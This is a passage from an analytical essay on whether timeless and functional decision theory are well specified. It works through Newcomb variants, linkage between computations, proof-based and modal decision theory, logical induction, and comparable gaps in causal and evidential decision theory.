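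With some numbers added, the case becomes a test of TDT. Let the man's life be worth 100 to him without children and 60 with them, and let never existing be worth 0. Let q be the chance that his father's choice follows the output the man supposes for himself, and assume that his father has a child whenever it doesn't. If the man lets his own existence vary with his output, having children is worth 60 and not having them is worth 100 × (1 − q), so he should have them if q is above 0.4. If he holds his existence fixed, he shouldn't have them whatever q is. Yudkowsky's answer to Parfit's hitchhiker suggests that he would let existence vary, but his formula doesn't specify whether to do so.

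Schwarz proposes avoiding the impossibility by having the agent ask what would happen if she were the kind of agent who takes both boxes. This is false of a one-boxer, but it could have been true. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares chose a mathematical falsehood instead. One likely reason is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If the agent had been a different kind of person, a good predictor would have noticed, but her copy in the other cell would have been the same. To change both players at once, she has to change the computation they share. Replacing the impossible supposition with Schwarz's would therefore put at risk the verdict that exact copies should cooperate.

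The most developed response is a 2026 post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which answers Schwarz, MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog together. Its author concedes that FDT as stated leans on counterpossible reasoning and on an undefined notion of sameness between algorithms, but calls these failures of formulation that leave the underlying idea intact. The post replaces FDT with "pragmatic FDT", which works like this:

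1. The agent works out which option CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is her default.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each one, she works out how she should respond to the problem if the matching process would respond in the same way, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real.
4. If the best of these responses is worth more than the default, she adopts it.

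The author replies that contradictions do harm only if the agent reasons far enough to reach one. Fixed rules about what counts as a match are meant to stop her before she does. CDT's surgery is similar, because cutting the arrows into an act means the agent need not ask what must have been different for her to perform it. The author admits that pragmatic FDT also fails in some cases, such as when a predictor rewards agents for choosing their second-best option. Pragmatic FDT is a new proposal, so at most it shows that someone could have written a more definite theory in the spirit of TDT.

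A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post gives an example of people reasoning usefully from what may be a mathematical falsehood. A standard test of whether a large number is prime picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If the large number were composite, each calculation would have at least a three in four chance of revealing it, so the number would pass twenty rounds less than once in a trillion attempts. Even when the number is prime, the person running the test has to ask how likely the results would be if it weren't. She can answer sensibly because she has a theorem about all composite numbers, but there is no comparable theorem about what would happen if a given agent's program returned something else.

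Supporters of FDT also reply that CDT has the same problem. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer. Schwarz, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, denies that CDT requires this. He says that when she asks what would happen if she took one box, she imagines her decision function producing that choice, and that Lewis's and Joyce's versions of CDT don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options. Another LessWrong commenter answers that Lewis relied on the closest possible world in which the agent acts differently, and asks whether there is any fact about which world is closest. That could be a gap in CDT too, though a milder one, since all the candidate worlds are possible.

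### Two calculators

Even with a rule for impossible suppositions, TDT and FDT would also need a rule for which physical processes are running the agent's computation. MacAskill argues that there is no fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. For 2 + 2, the first shows 4 and the second shows –4. If "–" marks a negative number in the foreign country, the second calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two are running different algorithms. If "–" marks a positive number there, they are running the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to read the displays.

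The same would then be true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her. Whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm would depend on how we interpret the simulation's output. She should take one box if the predictor has run her algorithm, and both if it was a different one. This applies to both TDT and FDT.

MacAskill adds that a strict theory of computation may not help. On most such theories, a physical process runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states in the right way, and there are usually many such mappings. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would mean supposing a different economy, and that difference could matter far more than the contents of the boxes.

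The argument about notation is the easier of the two to answer. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* counts two functions f and g as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one yields the other, that is, if g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹ for some reversible relabelling φ. The calculators are equivalent by this definition because adding or removing a minus sign turns either display into the other, whatever the manufacturer meant by the sign.

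The setup of Newcomb's problem also determines how to interpret the simulation's output. Suppose the simulation prints "–1" when it one-boxes, and the predictor's machinery fills the opaque box whenever "–1" appears. Someone who read the minus sign differently would describe the simulation differently, but "–1" would still lead to a full box.

A LessWrong commenter proposes that two programs are linked if proving what one does helps the agent prove what the other does. In the commenter's example, an agent in a red room plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. The agent is written in the programming language C, and the twin is written in c, an invented language that swaps the meanings of upper- and lower-case letters. The agent assumes that her program cooperates and considers the steps that led it to do so. The steps remain valid if "red" and "blue" are swapped throughout,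 so the program also cooperates in the blue room. Translating between C and c never changes what a program does, so the twin cooperates too. The same argument shows that if she defects, the twin defects, so she should cooperate.

This argument gives a linkage of 1 without requiring anyone to interpret a symbol. It depends on the program treating the two colours alike, which is true of a twin by design but may be false of anyone else.

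The problem of too many mappings is harder. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* deals with it by counting only matches that the agent can find, check and benefit from, and notes that no one has proposed a plausible match of this kind between a person's brain and the US economy. A commenter under Bentham's Bulldog's post prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's test, under which a system runs a program only if its parts correspond to the program's parts and would have changed in the right way if the inputs had been different, which is very unlikely to be true of an economy.

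These replies offer different standards for when two computations are the same, and the choice between them can affect what an agent should do. Chalmers's test depends on a system's internal structure. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* thinks instead that a decision theory should recognise two algorithms as the same when they do the same job, even in different ways. FDT, the successor to TDT, fits the commenter's standard because it considers only the function computed, while TDT doesn't specify how finely to divide computations. If an agent's opponent in a prisoner's dilemma always gives the same answers as she does but reaches them by another method, she should cooperate according to FDT, but TDT gives no clear verdict.

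Bentham's Bulldog describes a further puzzle in which someone who was psychologically identical to the agent until the game began has defected against her. That seems to be a reason for her to defect. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they are running different ones, so she should defect. Yudkowsky's procedure avoids this loop because the agent draws her diagram before she considers any option, so her choice can't change who shares her node, though she may have drawn the diagram wrongly.

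### Programs that are only partly alike

Few predictors simulate anyone exactly. MacAskill suggests that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or might paint a box the agent's favourite colour, knowing she will struggle to resist it. FDT would treat these as statistical correlations, so it would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's supporters could accept this, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

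If no arrow runs from the agent's output to the forecast, TDT clearly implies that she should take both boxes, whether or not one likes that verdict. TDT is underspecified when the predictor's method only partly overlaps with the agent's reasoning.

Bentham's Bulldog concentrates on these cases. Suppose the predictor runs a program that resembles the agent's and usually agrees with it, and the agent's program will output "one box". He thinks there is clearly no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's program would also output "both boxes" in the impossible situation where the agent's program does. He concludes that FDT doesn't determine a choice in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

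The obvious repair is to replace the missing fact with an ordinary conditional probability. The agent would ask how likely a forecast of "both boxes" is, given that her program outputs "both boxes". Bentham's Bulldog argues that this gives up what made the theory distinctive. If the predictor tests for a gene that makes people take both boxes, learning that one's program takes one box is evidence of not having the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing. But FDT is supposed to treat the gene as a mere correlation. He describes the result as an updateless form of EDT. Since a TDT agent updates first, the same repair would bring TDT close to ordinary EDT.

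He also considers using conditional probabilities only for the outputs of other algorithms, so that genes and lesions stay fixed. To show that this fails, he changes the smoking lesion case so that the lesion itself is harmless. An algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if she does, makes her less healthy and more inclined to smoke. Her decision not to smoke would then be evidence that the algorithm had found no lesion, so under the repaired theory she should not smoke.

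TDT can handle that example. An arrow runs from the lesion to the checking algorithm, and others run from there to her health and her liking for cigarettes. No arrow runs from her output to the algorithm, so she smokes. But the argument does show that correlation can't stand in for linkage. Bentham's Bulldog says that a proper measure must ignore both the correlation between decisions and irrelevant similarities, such as two people making similar jokes, and he can't see what is left for it to measure.

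An example shows when the missing number matters. Suppose that, with probability q, the predictor's program gives the same output the agent supposes for herself. Otherwise, the opaque box is full with a fixed probability r. Let M be the sum that may be in the opaque box and T the sum in the transparent one.

One box: M × [q + (1 − q)r]

Both boxes: T + M × (1 − q)r

The terms containing r cancel, so one-boxing is better by Mq − T, and the agent should take one box if q is greater than T/M. At the standard stakes, the threshold is 0.001, as found earlier. In the version Bentham's Bulldog uses, the opaque box may contain $2,000 and the other box contains $1,000, so the threshold is 0.5.

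The agent can't tell from a predictor's record which side of the threshold the predictor is on. The simulating predictor and the genetic tester described earlier have the same record, but their linkages are 0.98 and 0, respectively. A third predictor could also be right 99% of the time. She has a partial model of the agent's reasoning that determines her forecast in 40% of cases. In the rest, she relies on facts about the agent's upbringing, which give the right answer about 98.3% of the time.

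| Predictor, right 99% of the time | Linkage q | TDT, $1,000,000 against $1,000 | TDT, $2,000 against $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with some coin tosses | 0.98 | One box | One box |
| Partial model, with facts about upbringing | 0.4 | One box | Both boxes |
| Genetic test | 0 | Both boxes | Both boxes |

An EDT agent who knows only the 99% figure takes one box in all six cases. With the smaller stakes, she expects $1,980 from one box and $1,020 from both. A CDT agent takes both boxes every time. TDT's verdict depends on how the forecast is made, and the table could list values of q only because the example stipulated how often the forecast follows the agent's reasoning. An agent facing a real predictor with a partial model would have to work out that number herself.

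In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the probability that a match is real plays nearly the same role as q. The agent can estimate it with ordinary tests. She can feed both processes a wide range of inputs and look for one on which they differ, and she can run randomised trials to find out whether a predictor relies on a superficial correlation. These tests would distinguish a simulation from a gene. If the experimenter changes the payoffs, the agent's choice may change, and the simulation's output with it, but her genes will stay the same. A match can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to an insultingly low offer and have nothing else in common.

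This makes linkage something one can investigate, but agents who differ in their ability to find matches will still make different decisions, which the author accepts as legitimate. The post's verdicts are also not always easy to derive from its rule. The author expects an agent facing a perceptive human predictor with good instincts to usually take both boxes. But at the standard stakes, an agent who otherwise expects an empty box should value even a 1% chance of a real match at $10,000, ten times the $1,000 she gives up by leaving the other box.

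Allowing the linkage q to take any value between 0 and 1 answers another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a series of Newcomb problems in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point FDT would switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. If q rises gradually along the series, so does the advantage of one-boxing, and the recommendation changes where the two options are equally good. Any theory that compares expected utilities has such switching points. The objection is strong only against a version of FDT on which two processes either share an algorithm or have no link at all.

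Sometimes a full description of the case settles q. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his post, Bentham's Bulldog describes a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time. One predictor tests for the gene and puts $3,000 in the opaque box if the agent lacks it. The other simulates the agent, but the simulation is wrong exactly when the agent's choice doesn't match her gene, so the two predictors always make the same prediction. He says FDT would take both boxes against the first and one box against the second, which seems absurd.

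A commenter on the LessWrong copy shows that this is a mistake. If an agent with the gene took one box, her choice would no longer fit her gene, and the simulation would wrongly forecast "both boxes". Her output makes no difference to the forecast, so q is 0 in both cases and FDT takes both boxes each time, as does TDT. The version of the post on Bentham's Bulldog's own site omits the example but still lists the conclusion he drew from it among FDT's problems.

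Another LessWrong commenter agrees that it is unclear how to build diagrams of logical dependence, but thinks causal diagrams are hardly better founded because Pearl's definitions of causation are rather circular. The point about definitions is fair, but experiments can settle many disputes about causal arrows, which they can't do for arrows between computations.

### Which verdicts survive

A completion of TDT fills in what the theory leaves open so that it gives a verdict in every problem. If every completion that fits what Yudkowsky wrote gives the same verdict in a problem, the underspecification doesn't matter for that problem.

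His writings set at least two limits on how TDT can be completed. First, exact instances of a computation must change together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states the same requirement for FDT, where implementations of one function have identical results even under a counterfactual supposition. Second, anything that doesn't depend on the computation, such as a gene, must stay as it is. Someone who thinks that every supposition about mathematics works like a proof by contradiction will say that no completion can meet these limits. But we don't have to accept that model of supposition, and this conclusion is a reason to reject it for TDT's purposes.

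Within these limits, a TDT agent cooperates with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. She takes one box against a predictor who simulates her exactly, as long as the opaque box may contain more than the transparent one. She takes both boxes when the predictor relies on a gene, and she chews gum in the chewing gum problem. Bentham's Bulldog claims that FDT cannot give a result in any case without the missing account, but in a footnote he exempts algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated, which covers some of these verdicts.

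Timeless decision theory also recommends one-boxing at the standard stakes when the predictor uses a rough psychological sketch. A completion of the theory that covered only exact copies would set q to 0 and recommend taking both boxes, but Yudkowsky rules that completion out by drawing an arrow in this case. Any other completion recommends one-boxing as long as it sets q above 0.001.

The verdict no longer holds if the same predictor offers $2,000 against $1,000. It also fails in the prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks only a bit like the agent, where cooperation requires a linkage above 0.2, and in Procreation if the son doubts that his father reasoned exactly as he does. Completions of the theory that set q at 0.1 and at 0.6 both fit everything Yudkowsky wrote, but they disagree about all three cases.

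A supporter could answer that the agent is uncertain about q, as she might be about the chance of rain, and that a decision theory doesn't have to supply her probabilities. But we can eventually check rain forecasts against the weather and see whose were better. Running the agent's program and the predictor's on thousands of other problems would show how often they agree, but TDT has no rule for turning that rate of agreement into a value for q, so someone would still have to choose one.

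## Exact versions of the theory, and the gaps in its rivals

Defenders of timeless decision theory and its successors have two general answers to the charge that these theories leave too much open. The first is that exact versions exist for restricted settings, and a computer can work out the verdicts of some of them. The second is that CDT and EDT also have gaps, which philosophers have come to accept.

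The simplest exact version is TDT with the causal diagram already given. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on a website of explanatory essays, describes TDT as using an ordinary causal model in which some nodes stand for logical facts. The article claims that this handles all the standard dilemmas as well as causal decision theorists ever handled them. But it concedes that nobody has a general method for building these models, and that they may not suit anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places, which covers exact copies but not an opponent who is only partly similar.

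### Choosing by proof

Proof-based decision theory does without the diagram. Vladimir Slepnev set out a precise form of it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, crediting the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. The world is a computer program, the agent is a smaller program inside it, and the agent has the source code of both. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in a technical report for MIRI, describes the procedure in substance like this:

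1. For each action a, the agent searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, of a sentence of the form "if my program outputs a, the world program outputs utility u".
2. Once it has such a proof for every action, it compares the utilities.
3. It outputs the action with the highest one.

A search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end, so the agent also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given computation ever finishes.

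Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. The world program puts $1,000 in the transparent box. It runs the agent's program and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the output is "one box". It then runs the agent's program again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and adds up the money. Anyone who reads this code can prove that the output "one box" leads to $1,000,000 and the output "both boxes" leads to $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

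This agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor's copy shares a node with it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) counts this as a major advantage. A proof about what follows from the agent's output must account for every copy and variant of the agent in the world program, however the program contains them, so the agent needs no separate test for sameness.

Proof-based decision theory also has a definite supposition rule. The agent takes an output as a premise and deduces what follows. But Schwarz said this kind of supposition would be useless, because a false premise implies everything. The rule works only while the agent can't prove which option it will reject.

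### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a plausible-looking program for this agent that takes the $5. The program spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world program pays out whichever bill the agent takes, so one would expect the search to fail.

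The search succeeds because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem states that if the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true", they also prove X. Let G be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that G is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of G is then true, because the agent gets $5.
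3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true.
4. So if G is provable, G is true. This reasoning relies only on the two programs' source code, so the axioms prove it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, G is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical mistake, and G is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help.

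They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the program takes the $10 by default and looks only for a reason to take the $5. A program that tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds in favour of either bill will take the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But if someone replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one barely does, because it bypasses the complicated part of the program.

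TDT doesn't have this problem if the agent has an ordinary diagram. Arrows run from the output to the act and from the act to the payoff, so setting the output node to "take the $10" gives $10. The agent never deduces anything from the fact that its program would really have output something else, so Yudkowsky's surgery avoids spurious proofs. But he didn't say what supposition rule should replace deduction when the diagram isn't given.

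### Modal decision theory

As a safeguard, Slepnev's agent checks before comparing options whether the axioms prove that it won't take some action, and if they do, it takes that action. He calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms prove only truths, they can't prove that the agent will reject an option, because the agent would then take that option and make the proven statement false. So they can't prove both "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if it takes the $10, it gets $0", since together these imply that it doesn't take the $10. The first is easy to prove, so the second isn't provable, and the agent takes the $10.

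Modal decision theory is a later version that needs neither the safeguard nor the oracle. It uses provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what is provable, in which a computer can settle every question. The agent starts with the best outcome, checks each action in turn, and takes the first one it can prove leads to that outcome. If no action qualifies, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

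In the five-and-ten problem, this agent starts with the outcome of getting $10 and proves that taking the $10 bill leads to it. It can't act on a spurious proof that taking the $5 bill leads to $10, because it would then actually take the $5 bill and get $5, making the proof's conclusion false.

The same logic gives exact results for some games between different programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduces "modal agents" such as FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. If there is a proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other, each finds it and cooperates. Because this conditional is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects. The paper's results also cover programs that aren't copies of each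 other, and two of its authors wrote a computer program that checks them. In these games each side responds to how the other reasons, which Yudkowsky had placed outside the scope of the original TDT.

According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the modal agent does at least as well as any other modal decision theory on any problem where the payoff provably depends only on what the agent does. This holds when the modal agent's axioms are strong enough to prove what the other theory would choose on that problem and what payoff it would get.

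The guarantee doesn't extend to problems in which the payoff depends on what is provable about the agent. Suppose that one option pays $10. The other pays $20, unless it is provable that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. An agent that always takes the second option gets $20, since nobody can prove that it won't take it. The modal agent takes the $10. To see why, suppose it is provable that the second option pays nothing. The agent would take that option only if it had also proved that the option pays $20 or $10. But the two proofs would contradict each other about what the option pays, so it would be provable that the agent doesn't take it, and then the option does pay nothing. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that the second option pays nothing, and the agent rejects it because of this spurious proof.

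Soares and Fallenstein describe two more failures of the proof-based approach. In the first, a theorist asks which of three moves would be best for a program that always plays "Low". The payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The program provably never plays Medium, so it is also provable that if it plays Medium, it gets 3, and the method may pick Medium as the best move. A program that applies the method to its own choice avoids this error, but the method is evidently not a general account of what would happen if a program acted differently.

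The second failure occurs in a bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose a human knows that her opponent is a proof-based agent that can simulate her, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she will write 9, so it writes 1 and gets $1. The agent's choice is definite, but Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less money.

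*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) points out that the program for settling games between modal agents assumes the agents have unlimited computing power, and it lists several questions about versions with limited power as open problems. Most real choices also involve chance and incomplete knowledge, so an agent will rarely find a proof of exactly what follows from its output. If the world program specifies that an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time, the agent might be able to prove something about its expected payoff, but if the opponent merely grew up in the same town, there is nothing to prove, and the agent has no value for q.

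Proof-based and modal decision theory keep TDT's central idea, that the agent chooses an output rather than an act, but they aren't completions of TDT. They replace surgery with deduction, and researchers developed them as versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent that chooses a whole policy pays in the coin-toss case, where TDT refuses to pay, a refusal Yudkowsky regretted. Arbital accordingly lists TDT and the proof-based theory as separate special cases of logical decision theory, neither of them general. The exact results therefore show that an agent can choose outputs by a precise rule without incoherence, but not that Yudkowsky had written such a rule down.

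### Conditioning on an uncertain calculation

A natural way to handle chance and partial similarity is to replace proofs with probabilities. The agent treats "my program outputs a" as a statement of arithmetic whose truth it doesn't know, and calculates its expected utility conditional on that statement. Wei Dai favours this approach, which requires a theory of reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted.

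The leading theory is logical induction, which Garrabrant and others at MIRI introduced in 2016. It works like a market in which each mathematical statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement proves true, and the contract's price serves as the statement's probability. Simple trading programs try to profit from patterns in the prices. The algorithm sets prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, before anyone has calculated a distant digit of π, the price of "this digit is 7" should settle near 10 cents, because a program could exploit any lasting departure from that.

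*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how conditioning on such prices brings back the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent faces the problem every day and consults the market. A trader bets heavily that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. The price moves, and the agent takes the $5. Because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, it is void, and the trader loses no money and can make the same bet the next day. The market corrects bad predictions by making traders lose money on them, so it doesn't correct predictions about the outcome of an action the agent never takes.

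The usual remedy is to have the agent explore by taking each option at random on a small fraction of days. Some of the conditional bets are then settled, and the trader loses money. Like Slepnev's safeguard, exploration prevents the agent from being sure that it will reject an option.

But an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken predictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can foresee a settled habit of theft but not a random lapse. An applicant who stole only when exploring would learn that stealing is profitable, although she would not get the job if she stole habitually.

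The same difficulty affects Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's habits but not its random choices. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,000,000, and on the rare occasions it explores by taking both, it gets $1,001,000. An agent that usually takes both gets $1,000, and when it explores by taking one, it gets nothing. Whichever habit the agent starts with, its experience favours taking both boxes. If the predictor foresees the random choices too, the agent's experience favours taking one. So the verdict depends on how the agent explores and how much of that the predictor foresees, and the instruction to condition on one's output specifies neither.

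Using logical induction to select policies involves a further choice. In the comments on Finnveden's (2019) post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Demski describes a version in which a slowly growing function determines how long the agent thinks before it settles its policy for a given day. The more slowly the function grows, the better the agent keeps to policies chosen before it knew too much, but the longer it takes to become any good. Demski thinks it is a problem that the standard of rationality depends on a function someone has to choose.

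Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection in the same discussion. She thinks it is a mistake to assume a finished model of the world and then ask how to decide, because realistic agents have to learn their models. If an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and learns by trial and error, she argues, it will come to take one box because doing so brings the money. Its learned model will represent taking one box as causing the money to appear, whatever the physical causes are. This suggests that an agent could learn its linkage with a predictor from experience. But Kosoy says she is unsure how to handle cooperation between agents who simply reason alike, which is where TDT most needs a value for q.

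Logical induction does at least give a probability that the half-similar opponent cooperates, given that the agent's program outputs "cooperate". But this is an ordinary conditional probability applied to an unfinished calculation, so an agent that uses it is closer to an EDT agent that is uncertain about arithmetic than to one that performs surgery on a diagram. Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that conditioning on one's own output threatened to bring back many of EDT's difficulties.

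### What CDT leaves open

Defenders of TDT can fairly reply that its rivals may be no more complete. Arbital repeats Yudkowsky's complaint that causal decision theorists often take their counterfactuals as given, and therefore calls functional decision theory "no more informal" than CDT. Soares and Fallenstein say that CDT is underspecified.

Their first complaint is that a CDT agent needs a diagram with a variable for its act, a single node on which it can perform surgery. A sufficiently detailed description of a computer contains transistors and no such node, and the agent's boundary is harder to draw if it is spread over several machines. A coarse diagram can also leave out something important. If a computer might overheat and some of its options take more calculation than others, a diagram that shows only the finished act omits the heat produced in choosing it.

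A deeper problem arises if the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. A CDT agent should hold fixed whatever she can't causally influence, which seems to include both the past and the laws. But if she holds both fixed, only one act is possible, and she has nothing to compare it with. *Decision-making under determinism*, a blog post by Schwarz, presents this as a problem for CDT's basic instruction. To compare acts, she must let the past or the laws vary, and the instruction to look at causal effects doesn't settle which.

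The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has turned this into a series of counterexamples to CDT. In his bet on the past, the agent must choose between two bets on a proposition P, which states that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet now. Let the stakes be as follows:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Second bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

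If the agent holds the past fixed, she gives P the same probability p whichever bet she considers. The first bet is worth 11p − 1 dollars and the second 11p − 10, so the first is better by $9 for every value of p. But under determinism, anyone who takes the first bet makes P false and loses $1, while anyone who takes the second wins $1, so an EDT agent takes the second.

This case is close to Newcomb's problem, and a committed causal decision theorist may not be troubled by it. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a post on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz reports that his intuition goes against Ahmed's. He thinks the real challenge is a second case, about the laws of nature.

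In the second case, the agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory S. She can affirm or deny S, and she wants only to speak the truth. On Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, if she had acted differently, the past would have been almost entirely the same, and a small violation of the actual laws would have produced the different act. Suppose she is 99% confident of S and thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny it.

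Affirming S would be right only if S is true and she is going to affirm it, which has a probability of 49.5%. If S is true and she is going to deny it, affirming it would require a breach of S, so S would have been false. Denying S would be right if S is false, which has a probability of 1%. It would also be right if S is true and she is going to affirm it, because denying it would then require a breach. The total is 50.5%, so under CDT she should deny S. The difference between the two figures always equals the probability that S is false, so she should deny S unless she is certain that it is true.

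Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, accept that this is a bad result but blame the standard account of counterfactuals rather than CDT. In a further paper, Sandgren and Williamson propose that rational agents give no weight to outcomes that the agents believe involve breaking the laws. Without those outcomes, affirming is right whenever S is true and denying is right only when S is false, so the agent affirms S.

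In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon agrees that this avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such a doubt could arise if a predictor calculates the agent's choice from the past and the laws, because a wrong forecast would then require a breach of the laws. If outcomes with wrong forecasts are excluded, one-boxing goes with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, so the agent takes one box.

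Adam Elga has argued that the conflict is general, because no supposition rule can both give the intuitive answer in a bet about the laws and take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2024) replies that his proof assumes too much about how a CDT agent must suppose things in the two problems. She relies on the fact that an agent's probabilities, and so the values CDT gives the agent's options, can depend on what the agent expects to choose. Philosophers haven't agreed on a repair, so CDT's verdict in the bet about the laws depends on which version one uses.

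TDT has a surprisingly natural answer to both of Ahmed's cases. A TDT agent can hold the physical past and the laws fixed, because she supposes a different answer to a calculation that connects them to her act. P is a claim about what the past leads to, so its truth depends on her output, and she takes the second bet. Arbital credits Drescher with a similar observation, that by raising a hand today a person controls whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to that act. The truth of S doesn't depend on her output, so she remains 99% confident of it and affirms it. But this reasoning requires her to suppose something mathematically impossible, which is what critics complain about.

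One repair to CDT also relies on counterpossibles. Schwarz once suggested that CDT could get the right answer about the laws by using impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently but the past and the laws stay the same. He says that Williamson and Sandgren also develop the idea, and that it has its own drawbacks. A causal decision theorist who adopts it can hardly object to counterpossibles as such. Logicians have studied this kind of reasoning at least since Daniel Nolan's work on impossible worlds in 1997, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution. A TDT agent could use a logic to work out which conclusions follow from a counterpossible, but she would still need to know how much a half-similar opponent's choice changes with her own.

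### What EDT leaves open

EDT doesn't use counterfactuals, so determinism causes it less trouble. But the conditional probabilities it needs are undefined for any option the agent is certain she won't take. This rarely matters for a person who is still making up her mind, but it matters more for a computer program that has access to its own code and can compute what it will do.

Making the agent slightly uncertain gives these probabilities values, but they may be the wrong ones. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse option and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the options are again the $5 and the $10, and repairing the damage would cost $1,000. Given that the agent takes the $10, a cosmic ray has almost certainly damaged it, so EDT values that option at about −$990 and recommends the $5. The agent takes the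 $5, as it expected to, and never gets evidence that its reasoning was bad. In TDT, setting the output to "take the $10" doesn't damage any circuits, so the agent takes the $10.

One could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them as ratios. EDT would then give a verdict even when an agent is certain of her choice. But we would need to say which probabilities are reasonable conditional on an act with probability zero, which is much like the question about counterpossibles.

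### Whether the gaps are comparable

Demski says that "causal", "evidential" and "logical" name clusters of ideas, not fully formal theories. There are many ways to formalise causal counterfactuals, he says, and they may have significantly different consequences. "Evidential" means basically one thing, though the details depend on how one treats uncertainty. There is no accepted account of logical counterfactuals.

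This defeats the most sweeping complaint against TDT. If any theory with an unfinished supposition rule has no content, then CDT has none either, and few critics of TDT would accept that. But more of TDT remains to be specified. It begins with a causal diagram, so it shares CDT's problem of choosing variables. Soares and Fallenstein say that the diagram for an updateless theory is "significantly more difficult" to construct than the one for CDT. The extra work is identifying which physical processes implement the agent's algorithm or related ones, and a TDT diagram requires it too.

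The gaps also open up in different problems:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 against $1,000, with a 99% predictor who uses a rough psychological sketch | Both boxes | One box | Open |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a half-similar opponent | Defect | Depends on how strongly the choices correlate | Open |
| Bet on the past | First bet, if the past stays fixed | Second bet | Second bet |
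| Affirming or denying well-supported laws | Deny on the standard account, affirm on some repairs | Affirm | Affirm |
| $5 or $10, when the agent is certain of taking the $5 | $10 | No verdict | $10 |

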